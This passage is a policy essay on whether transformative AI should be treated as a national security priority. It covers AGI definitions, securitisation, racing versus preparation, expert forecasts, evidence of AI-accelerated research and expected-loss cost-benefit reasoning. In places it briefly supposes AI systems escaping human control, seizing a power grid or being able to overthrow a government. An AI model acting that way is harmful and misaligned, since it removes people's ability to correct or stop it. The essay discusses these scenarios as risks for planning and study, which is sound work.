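# Low-probability transformative AI as a national security priority, and how states respond

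## What it means to make an unlikely technology a security priority

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the economy or the balance of power about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. No AI has yet had effects on that scale, and estimates of when that might happen vary widely, although many forecasters no longer think it improbable. Some researchers, officials and executives argue that governments should treat it as a national security matter without waiting for the estimates to converge. They reason that if the technology could decide a war, upend an economy or slip out of human control, a state would run a very large risk by ignoring even a slim chance of it. Governments have reasoned this way before, including about the atomic bomb, and have sometimes been right.

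AI puts governments in an odder position than the atomic bomb did, because private companies are building it. Segal's Council on Foreign Relations essay *The AI Balance of Power* puts American private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, against roughly $3.3 billion of federal money for non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. A government that declares AI a security matter is asserting a claim over a technology it does not own, and its officials often understand that technology less well than the people selling it.

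### Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence

The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) introduced the term "transformative AI" in 2016 for AI that sets off a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser says most readers underestimated the scale of this change because they had heard talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" and pictured something of that size. To correct this, Muehlhauser used a chart of six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, on which the Industrial Revolution dwarfs the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars. According to *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), even surveillance that permanently helped authoritarian governments suppress dissent would fall far short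 of being transformative in this sense.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work. It remains hypothetical, and Segal cautions that it is "not a given".

AGI and superintelligence describe what a system can do, whereas "transformative" describes its effect on the world, which can come decades later. Language models drafted *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), and researchers at the think tank RAND checked and revised it. The study distinguishes three moments. A capability first exists somewhere, probably inside the company that developed it. Later, people put it to wide use, and later still, its effects show up in productivity, jobs or military power. In American manufacturing,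 the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. So a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Software spreads faster than electrical equipment did, though, so the delay may be shorter for AI.

No definition of AGI is universally accepted, partly because "human-level" has no fixed meaning. People differ enormously in ability, schooling and tools, and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that no standard set of tasks defines the term. Similar systems can therefore pass or fail depending on the test. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 an AGI score of 57 percent, using a test, described by Sarma and colleagues, that divides intelligence into ten domains borrowed from psychology. Within months Daniela Amodei, the president of the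 AI company Anthropic, suggested that some commercial models had already reached a kind of AGI. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), Amodei's evidence was that Anthropic's model Claude could code about as well as the company's top engineers.

Another problem is that Amodei has a product to sell. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each circulate a definition of AGI that suits their own plans. The paper treats AGI as a contested concept in the philosopher W. B. Gallie's sense, meaning that the rival parties know the term is in dispute and use the dispute to their own advantage.

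The vagueness of the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) creates practical problems for governments. In December 2025 the US Congress ordered the Pentagon to write a policy for AI systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", but the law defines "artificial intelligence" and not AGI (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, 2025). In war games that RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy advice varied dramatically with the definition they had in mind and how much warning they thought they had. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that many of the about 80 people at a September 2025 forum in the US Capitol preferred to ask about specific abilities, such as whether a system can automate research, work alone for long periods, or contribute to military decisions. That seems the better approach for security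 planning, since a system could be dangerous in the hands of a hacker or a bioweapons maker well before anyone agrees to call it general.

### What the security label changes

A security priority is a matter to which a state gives the money, senior attention, secrecy or exceptional powers that it reserves for grave threats. A state may give some of these without the others. At the Pentagon, AGI has so far received senior attention, at least on paper, and little else. The law of December 2025 also created a Pentagon committee on advanced AI, led by the department's second-ranking civilian and the country's second-ranking military officer. But Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA*, and it may meet only three or four times before its report is due in January 2027.

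Exceptional powers have more effect. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 set up a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Around the same time, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons. An ordinary customer who dislikes a supplier's terms goes elsewhere, but the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, in what Segal calls an apparent bid to punish it.

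Secrecy works more slowly, through security agencies' power to classify information and choose who takes part in a programme. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that once AGI development moves behind a security perimeter, outsiders lose the direct experience that would let them doubt an official account of the threat. Public debate also shrinks. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) complains that questions with several legitimate answers, such as how tightly to regulate AI companies, become yes-or-no questions of national survival. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf (2025) objects that talk of an arms race has let AI companies and safety organisations decide how much risk to human life is acceptable, which Khlaaf believes should be decided by democratic debate. These are critics' arguments, and nobody has measured how much debate the national security label suppresses.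 The mechanism is still plausible, and its effect is strongest when the threat is hypothetical, because there is then little public evidence to argue over.

International relations scholars call this securitisation. Someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of a state or community, and so wins acceptance for urgent measures outside normal politics. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) traces the idea to Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and others at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute. The term applies whether or not the threat is real.

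The audience that has to accept the claim may be small. *'Securitization' revisited* cites the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003, when Tony Blair failed to win over the public but won the vote in Parliament, which was enough. Securitisation also comes in degrees. Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* puts the Manhattan Project and aircraft carriers at one end of a spectrum, energy production in the middle, and computers and the internet near the other end.

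A state can also treat something as a danger without taking emergency measures. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, coded 25 American texts about AI and found two vocabularies in those written by government. When officials use the language of threat, they name an adversary and justify secrecy and unconstrained action. When they use the language of risk, they look for conditions that could lead to harm and call for safety margins and regulation. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, militarisation accounted for 10.67 percent of the codings and regulation for 3.34 percent. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.60 and 20.32 percent. Such coding depends on the coders' judgement, and a difference was to be expected between a defence-minded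 commission and an order about safe AI. But the order took the dangers seriously, and its main demand, that developers of the largest models report on their training and test results, resembles what regulators already ask of drug makers and the aviation industry.

### Three claims that travel together

People who want AI to be a security priority may be making any of three claims, and often don't distinguish between them. The attention claim is that even a small chance of transformative AI deserves serious government attention. The ranking claim is that it deserves priority over other threats. The race claim is that being first to develop transformative AI deserves priority over everything else.

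In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told the US Senate that the emergence of AGI is plausible and its consequences would be profound, so the national security community should "take it seriously" and plan for it. This argument does not rank AGI above other concerns. Sarma and colleagues compare the emergence of AGI to a war over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001, which governments need to plan for even if they think it unlikely.

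Ranking AI against other security threats requires a comparison, which evidence about AI alone cannot provide. An Australian expert assessment ranked every AI risk it covered above traditional concerns such as terrorist attacks on public transport or the security of fuel supplies, according to The Strategist's *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps*.

The January 2026 strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, makes an argument close to the race claim. Its stated aim is American "Military AI Dominance". Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in it that "speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. The strategy is about getting AI into the armed forces, not building AGI, but the reasoning is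 similar in that coming second is treated as the worst outcome, so caution must give way.

People can accept the attention claim without accepting the race claim. A government that pays astronomers to watch for asteroids on a collision course, for example, accepts the attention claim about asteroids without being in a race. Mitre wants the government to plan for AGI but lists the contest for it among the dangers, since a quest for superiority could cause a war it was meant to deter. Someone might also reject the race claim because they think using AI matters more than inventing it. Several participants at the forum in the Capitol took roughly that view, expecting the advantage to go to whichever country spreads good-enough AI through its economy, as China is trying to do. The Australian experts can put AI at the top of their list even though no Australian company is competing to build the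 most advanced models.

The fullest evidence that people hold these views separately comes from *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 111 national security practitioners between April and July 2026. Most had served in the US government, and 63 percent expected AGI-like systems by 2032. Yet respondents leaned towards caution when balancing speed against safety, and 61 percent of those who answered both questions put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's announcement of the results, describes that level as the risk they would tolerate to continue pursuing global AI leadership, so the question is almost a direct test of the race claim.

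The 61 percent figure is an unreliable measure of opinion in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to build superintelligence, supported the survey. More than 93 percent of the respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they are hardly typical of the security establishment. "At or above" also includes anyone whose estimate exactly matched their limit. Still, the figure is enough to show that well-informed people can expect AGI soon and not want to race for it.

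That combination is coherent because the race claim rests on three premises that have little to do with how likely the technology is: that the leader would gain a large and lasting advantage, that haste would deliver the lead, and that giving up caution along the way would do less harm than coming second. Someone who raises their estimate of the chance of transformative AI from 1 percent to 90 percent has a much stronger reason to pay attention, but has learned nothing about whether those premises are true.

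### Preparation, racing and the security dilemma

Preparation means taking measures that help whether or not the technology arrives, such as monitoring, emergency plans and stronger defences, while racing means speeding up development to be first, at the expense of caution. In a video published with the Senate testimony, Mitre says that to prepare, officials should learn what the technology can do, try it out in security work, and plan for events such as a Chinese breakthrough or a loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct or stop an advanced AI system. The Federation of American Scientists lists "no-regrets" actions, including war games, the government's own capacity to test AI models, secure channels for companies to report incidents, and a coordinating office modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center.

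If AI progress stalled tomorrow, most of that would still be worth having, but a crash programme to build AGI would not. An advisory commission to Congress recommended such a programme in 2024, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Speakers at the forum in the Capitol thought a centralised state effort would be infeasible, and perhaps counterproductive, in a field so open, global and private.

Many measures fall between racing and prudent preparation. One example, from Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, is a rule that AI companies must guard the weights of their best models, the numbers that make up a trained system. The rule keeps the weights from China, which helps in a race, and from terrorists, which helps whether or not there is a race. Mitre suggests that the US government look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon", which may be prudent research but would look a lot like racing to Beijing.

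The political scientist John Herz named this problem the "security dilemma" in 1950. When one state tries to make itself safer, others feel less safe and respond in kind, and all of them can end up worse off even though none wanted a fight. Robert Jervis added in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. AI makes the two kinds of measures hard to tell apart, because a model that finds flaws in a country's own networks can also find them in an enemy's.

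Mitre told the Senate that governments' beliefs about the feasibility of AGI, and about the first-mover advantage (whatever a state gains by having AGI before its rivals), could matter as much as the technology itself. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe the extreme case, in which a state bombs a rival's data centres because it believes, rightly or wrongly, that the rival is close to a transformative system.

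## How likely transformative AI is, and how far the estimates can be trusted

A state that bombed a rival's data centres would be acting on three predictions: that AGI was close, that it would let its owner dominate everyone else, and that the rival would have it first. When people argue about "the probability" of transformative AI, some mean only the first prediction and others mean all three together, which is less likely than the first alone.

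### A likely technology can carry an unlikely threat

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AGI arrives by 2040, and a 20 percent chance that, if it does, it gives its first owner a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others. (Scholars disagree about whether any lead in AI could be that large.) Suppose also that, if AGI does give such an advantage, a rival has a 30 percent chance of building it first unless our government acts. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 3 percent.

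These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic works for any others, provided each one assumes the earlier steps have happened. Raising the probability of AGI by 2040 to 90 percent, and changing nothing else, raises the final figure only to 5.4 percent. Errors also multiply, so if all three guesses are half what they should be, the true figure is 24 percent, and if all three are double what they should be, it is under 0.4 percent.

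Loss of control depends on fewer conditions, because an AI system could escape whoever built it, and the builder's country would hardly matter. With the same 50 percent chance of AGI and, say, a 10 percent chance that humans then lose control, the overall probability is 5 percent.

It is hard to estimate what will happen "unless our own government acts", because nobody can say what doing nothing about AI would look like. Malcolm Sharpe, a reader commenting on an essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, pointed out that an asteroid's path does not depend on us, so astronomers can estimate the danger of doing nothing and then how much a deflection mission would change it. AI exists only because people build it, and companies make it more controllable in the course of making it useful. A rival's chance of being first is also hard to estimate, because it depends partly on how the rival reacts to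 us.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 1 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, so that AI is still only a capable assistant, and 5 percent if it is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The overall estimate was 2 percent, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). On these medians, becoming certain of rapid progress would raise the estimate from 2 to 5 percent.

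The same experts attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid case, and about 30 percent in the slow one. This gives some support to the claim that AI deserves priority, at least among threats to a large part of humanity.

### What forecasters expected in mid-2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs surveys through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It recruited more than 300 experts, 60 "superforecasters" with unusually good records of predicting events, and 1,400 members of the public.

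In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute reported the panel's AGI forecasts from April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a system had to be on sale and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It could cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

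The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 and a 20 percent chance by 2039. These percentages are approximate because they come from multiplying the medians of two questions.

The panel also estimated the size of AI's impact by 2040, on a scale where electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance to level 8, 24 percent to level 9 and 11 percent to level 10. If an impact like the Industrial Revolution's falls near the boundary between levels 8 and 9, these answers imply a 35 to 70 percent chance of transformative AI by 2040. That is well above the roughly 20 percent chance they gave to AGI by about the same date. The experts may expect AI to transform the world without passing the strict test for AGI, or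 their answers may be inconsistent.

Some of these forecasts soon became outdated. The panel predicted how long a software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the independent evaluator METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

### The evidence of autumn 2026

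Much of the evidence that has changed people's minds since then came from inside the AI companies. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal performance data, computing use and staff surveys. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research.

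The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) also discloses that much of the evidence METR found most informative had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of that evidence, so outsiders have to take part of the conclusion on trust.

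A pseudonymous writer offers a less dramatic explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024. The speed of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through problems step by step. The speed of Anthropic's progress doubled in late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same one-off gain later. If so, there is less reason to expect the acceleration to cause further acceleration. METR saw evidence that this writer did not, but the public data fit both explanations.

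Pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of its training, is the subject of a similar dispute. OpenAI published loss figures for 13 of its models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests a mundane explanation, that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of ordinary research at once. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Broader capability indexes show no matching jump. METR has proposed that this is because models differ in how well they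 use longer outputs, but according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), that is only a hypothesis so far.

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews many of the field's leading researchers, would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, partly because of METR's finding and progress in mathematics. In 2024, AI could barely solve high-school competition problems, but in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that carry a million-dollar reward. Patel grants that AI has shown little talent for inventing new theories, but argues that AI research mostly rewards persistence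 on well-defined problems, where AI does best.

Two weeks later Patel hosted a discussion between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They disagreed about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI so quickly that it soon outdoes every human expert. Erdil put the chance of this before 2029 at about 20 percent, and Kokotajlo at more than 50 percent (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both thought the gap between their probabilities was not huge, and that society needs a plan in either case.

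Paul Christiano, another researcher, is more alarmed than Erdil. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays his estimate of a one-in-three chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. These are the views of a few people with strong opinions, so they show how far informed people disagree but are weak evidence of what the average expert believes.

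Even the arrival of AGI involves several separate questions. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates whether AI will soon automate AI research from whether progress would then keep accelerating. METR's findings changed Davidson's mind a great deal about the first question but only moderately about the second, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress. METR also considered speed and danger separately. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

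### How wording changes the answer

Small changes to a question can shift a forecast by decades. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave even odds by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and the combined forecast gave even odds by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they were 69 years apart.

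The answers to the questions about danger were also odd. The median answer was a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. When the question specified that the cause would be humans' inability to control AI, the median rose to 10 percent, although that is only one way the broader event could happen.

Forecasting websites need questions with clear answers, which can make the questions too easy. Metaculus, one such site, defined "human-machine intelligence parity" by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Its forecasters gave a 95 percent chance of parity by 2040, while the LEAP experts' figures for AGI imply about 20 percent by 2039.

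The institute misreported the answers to one LEAP question. In 2025 it asked panelists what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. It reported their answers as the probability of each outcome. But a panelist who was sure that a quarter of the panel would say "rapid" would answer 25 percent, however likely they thought rapid progress was. After critics explained the error, the institute revised its report and the post *Introducing LEAP*.

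Estimates of "doom" are the hardest to compare, because people use the word for different things. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance at 99.99 percent. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, puts it at 10 to 20 percent but says anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

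### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. One reason is that transformative AI has no obvious reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases from which to work out how often something happens. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from craters and the physics of orbits. Comparing transformative AI to electricity suggests slow change that people survive, while comparing it to the arrival of a more intelligent species suggests grave danger. The record of past AGI predictions suggests that it will arrive later than forecast. There is no agreed way to choose among these classes, and the choice largely determines the estimate.

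That leaves subjective probability, which expresses how strongly a person believes something, for instance as betting odds. Such numbers can be informative. Events to which a good forecaster assigns a 20 percent chance happen about one time in five, and anyone can check this once enough questions have been settled. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions and contracts. Collective forecasts generally matched outcomes but showed systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

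AGI will arrive once, if at all, so nobody can build up a record of predicting it. Accuracy on short-range forecasts does not show whose long-range forecasts to trust either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well. People who agree about next year's test scores can still disagree about what the scores mean. Informed observers also did not foresee the recent acceleration in AI R&D. Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

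The careers organisation 80,000 Hours concludes in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that none of the expert forecasts seems especially reliable. It also found that every group of experts had shortened its estimates in recent years.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that fit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Aryeh Englander, another reader of the newsletter, replied that because the risk is uncertain, the policies should also do some good if it is high. This seems right, because a government that rejects every estimate still has to set a budget, and that budget will reflect a guess about the risk. The Federation of American Scientists reports that people at the forum in the US Capitol reached a similar view. They called past AGI forecasts unreliable but broadly agreed that uncertainty strengthened the case for planning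 early.

### AI as a normal technology

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor set out a prediction they call "AI as normal technology". They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with people remaining in control. They consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent.

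Like Sarma and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor expect a delay between a new capability and its effects, because product development and adoption both take time. They examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to inform decisions about them, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on statistical techniques that are decades old. Caution is often justified where mistakes are dangerous. A sepsis-detection tool seemed accurate when the health software company Epic tested it, but it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Many people can also adopt a technology without using it much. By August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

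Those usage figures are now more than two years old. A more serious objection is that some important uses need very little diffusion. An AI company can use a new model in its own laboratory without waiting for hospitals or regulators, and METR studied this kind of internal use at Anthropic. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agrees with critics that current models lack the learning abilities needed to automate all white-collar work, but still expects them to speed up AI research. To break into foreign networks, an intelligence agency likewise needs a capable system and a skilled team, but not a reorganised economy.

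The normal-technology view therefore gives good reasons to doubt that AGI would quickly remake a country's industry and armed forces, which a decisive advantage might require. Its reasons to doubt that AI research itself will accelerate are weaker.

### Borrowing a method from insurers

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to produce more useful numerical estimates when there is no relevant history to draw on. They start from the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where the odds are known, and uncertainty, where we can list the possible outcomes but not their odds. They think AI is harder still, because nobody can list all the possible outcomes.

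Terrorism insurance offers a precedent, because American law requires insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one scenario from 2024, a car bomb explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and a wind from the southwest spreads 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium. Because the scenario specifies the place, the amount of caesium and the wind, an insurer can work out which of its customers' buildings and workers would be in the plume.

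Under the proposal, one team would write AI scenarios in this kind of detail. Underwriters, working independently, would then estimate how likely each scenario is and what it would cost, and officials would use summaries of the results. The teams would repeat the process regularly. In its simplest form, the mathematics comes from insurance. The total loss by time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

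where N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to that time and each Z is the cost of one. An estimate drawn only from history leaves out everything that has not happened yet. Each round of scenario-writing adds events that somebody can at least try to price. It can also calm people down, since a frightening story may look much less likely once its author has to spell out every step.

In the Atlanta exercise, however, insurers estimate only the cost of the bomb, not its likelihood. For AI, the likelihood is harder to estimate than the cost. An underwriter can use property values and radiation science to assess a caesium bomb, but would have little except judgement to go on for an AI system that seizes control of a power grid. The method seems most promising for limited harms such as a power grid seizure. It would be less useful for a rival's world domination, which no insurer covers, and where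 a price might only make a guess look more reliable than it is.

### Who can still call it unlikely

As of December 2026, it is reasonable to think that AGI is unlikely before 2030. Erdil's figures and the LEAP medians both support this, although LEAP's experts answered before METR published its findings from Anthropic. The view that AGI is unlikely this century is much harder to defend, since the median expert and the median superforecaster both put the chance at 80 percent. General distrust of forecasts is not enough to justify that view, because it also counts against a confident prediction that AGI won't arrive.

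The later links leave more room for doubt. Someone could be nearly certain of AGI and still give a rival only a few percent chance of using it to dominate the world. They could also agree with the median LEAP expert that a catastrophe on the scale of a tenth of humanity is unlikely by 2050, even if progress is rapid. But these links also have the thinnest evidence. No country has gained a decisive advantage from AI, and humans have not yet lost control of a highly capable system, so an estimate of 1 percent is about as hard to support as one of 30 percent.

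Smaller dangers appear more likely. The median LEAP expert gave a 62 percent chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would drive an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. If progress is rapid, the experts saw about a one-in-four chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. This threat to national security could arise without a foreign rival or an AI that escapes human control.

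## The expected-loss argument: why a small chance can justify large spending

Governments often spend money on dangers they think are unlikely, such as asteroid strikes. Economists usually work out how much to spend by multiplying the probability of a harm by its size, which gives the expected loss, and then estimating how much of that loss a particular measure would remove. People who want governments to take transformative AI seriously can use this reasoning to answer the objection that the disaster probably won't happen.

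### The argument and its test

The argument depends on four premises: an AI catastrophe would do enormous damage, the chance of one is not negligible, governments can reduce that chance, and the reduction is worth more than it costs and more than anything else the same money could buy.

Most public debate is about the damage and the chance, but a government that knew both exactly would still not know what to spend. If nothing it could do would make any difference, the right budget would be zero. So the test for any measure is whether

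(fall in probability) × (loss) > cost.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that AI causes a loss of $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion. A programme that cuts the chance by a tenth, from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, is worth 0.001 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion. A government should therefore fund it at $4 billion but not at $15 billion. Comparing the cost with the whole $100 billion would be a mistake, because the programme leaves most of that expected loss in place. The one percent doctrine goes further and treats the 1 percent chance as a certainty.

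Now suppose the same programme rushes untested systems into use, which adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of an accident that would also cost $10 trillion. The gain disappears, and the government has spent $4 billion to exchange one danger for another, even though advocates of the programme were right about how likely and severe the original threat was.

### Putting a value on lives

The worst AI scenarios involve deaths, so the test needs a way to compare deaths with money. Economists use the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, and each would pay $1,420 to eliminate it, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent an average of one death. The value of a statistical life is then $14.2 million, the current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic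 Analysis* (2021). The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million.

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to estimate what people would pay for safety. Researchers can ask people directly, or they can observe choices such as buying smoke alarms and bicycle helmets or accepting dangerous jobs for higher wages. American agencies rely mainly on wage data. They also discount future benefits by between 2 and 7 percent a year, so a life saved in ten years counts for less than a life saved today.

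### A $400 billion programme

Shulman and Thornley use these ordinary tools to argue that the United States spends far too little on preventing catastrophes. They think the lives of people already here are reason enough to act. They are partly correcting their fellow longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's long-term future and often say that extinction would be uniquely bad because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. That argument would also justify ruinous taxes for a minuscule reduction in the risk, which no electorate would accept.

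In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. If these risks are independent, they combine to about 17 percent a century, or 1.85 percent a decade. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine. Each American therefore has about a 1 percent chance of dying this way in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

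Ord multiplies a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within a century by a 20 percent chance that it then destroys humanity's long-term potential, which gives a 10 percent risk. Spread evenly over the century, that implies a risk of about 2.5 percent by 2050. The LEAP experts gave a slightly lower figure, 2 percent, for a smaller disaster, one that kills a tenth of humanity.

Shulman and Thornley consider a programme that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and, they assume, reduce the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that would save 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Transportation Department's range at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7 percent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion,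 still well above the cost. About 80 percent of the benefit would go to Americans alive today.

These inputs are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley expect a reduction of 0.5 points, which makes the benefits more than five times the cost. With the department's main estimate for 2021 of $11.8 million a life and a discount rate of 3 percent, the ratio rises above 20. They also try a stricter standard from medicine, which values each year of healthy life at $100,000. Under that standard, the cautious inputs give benefits of $412 billion, only just more than the programme's cost.

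Very little of this money is for AI. Of the roughly $320 billion in listed items, about $300 billion would go to pandemic measures, including a network to monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, and up to $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance. The pandemic measures would be worth buying even if they only prevented another Covid-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Disasters of that size happen about once a century, so we can estimate their odds from history, but there is no such record for AI.

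With the same cautious inputs, however, spending $10 billion would need to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by only about 1 in 65,000 to pay for itself.

### Jones's model, and a problem with it

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers AI alone. He starts with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3 percent of the people it infected. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP to limit the deaths, mostly by staying at home. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per head of about $85,000.

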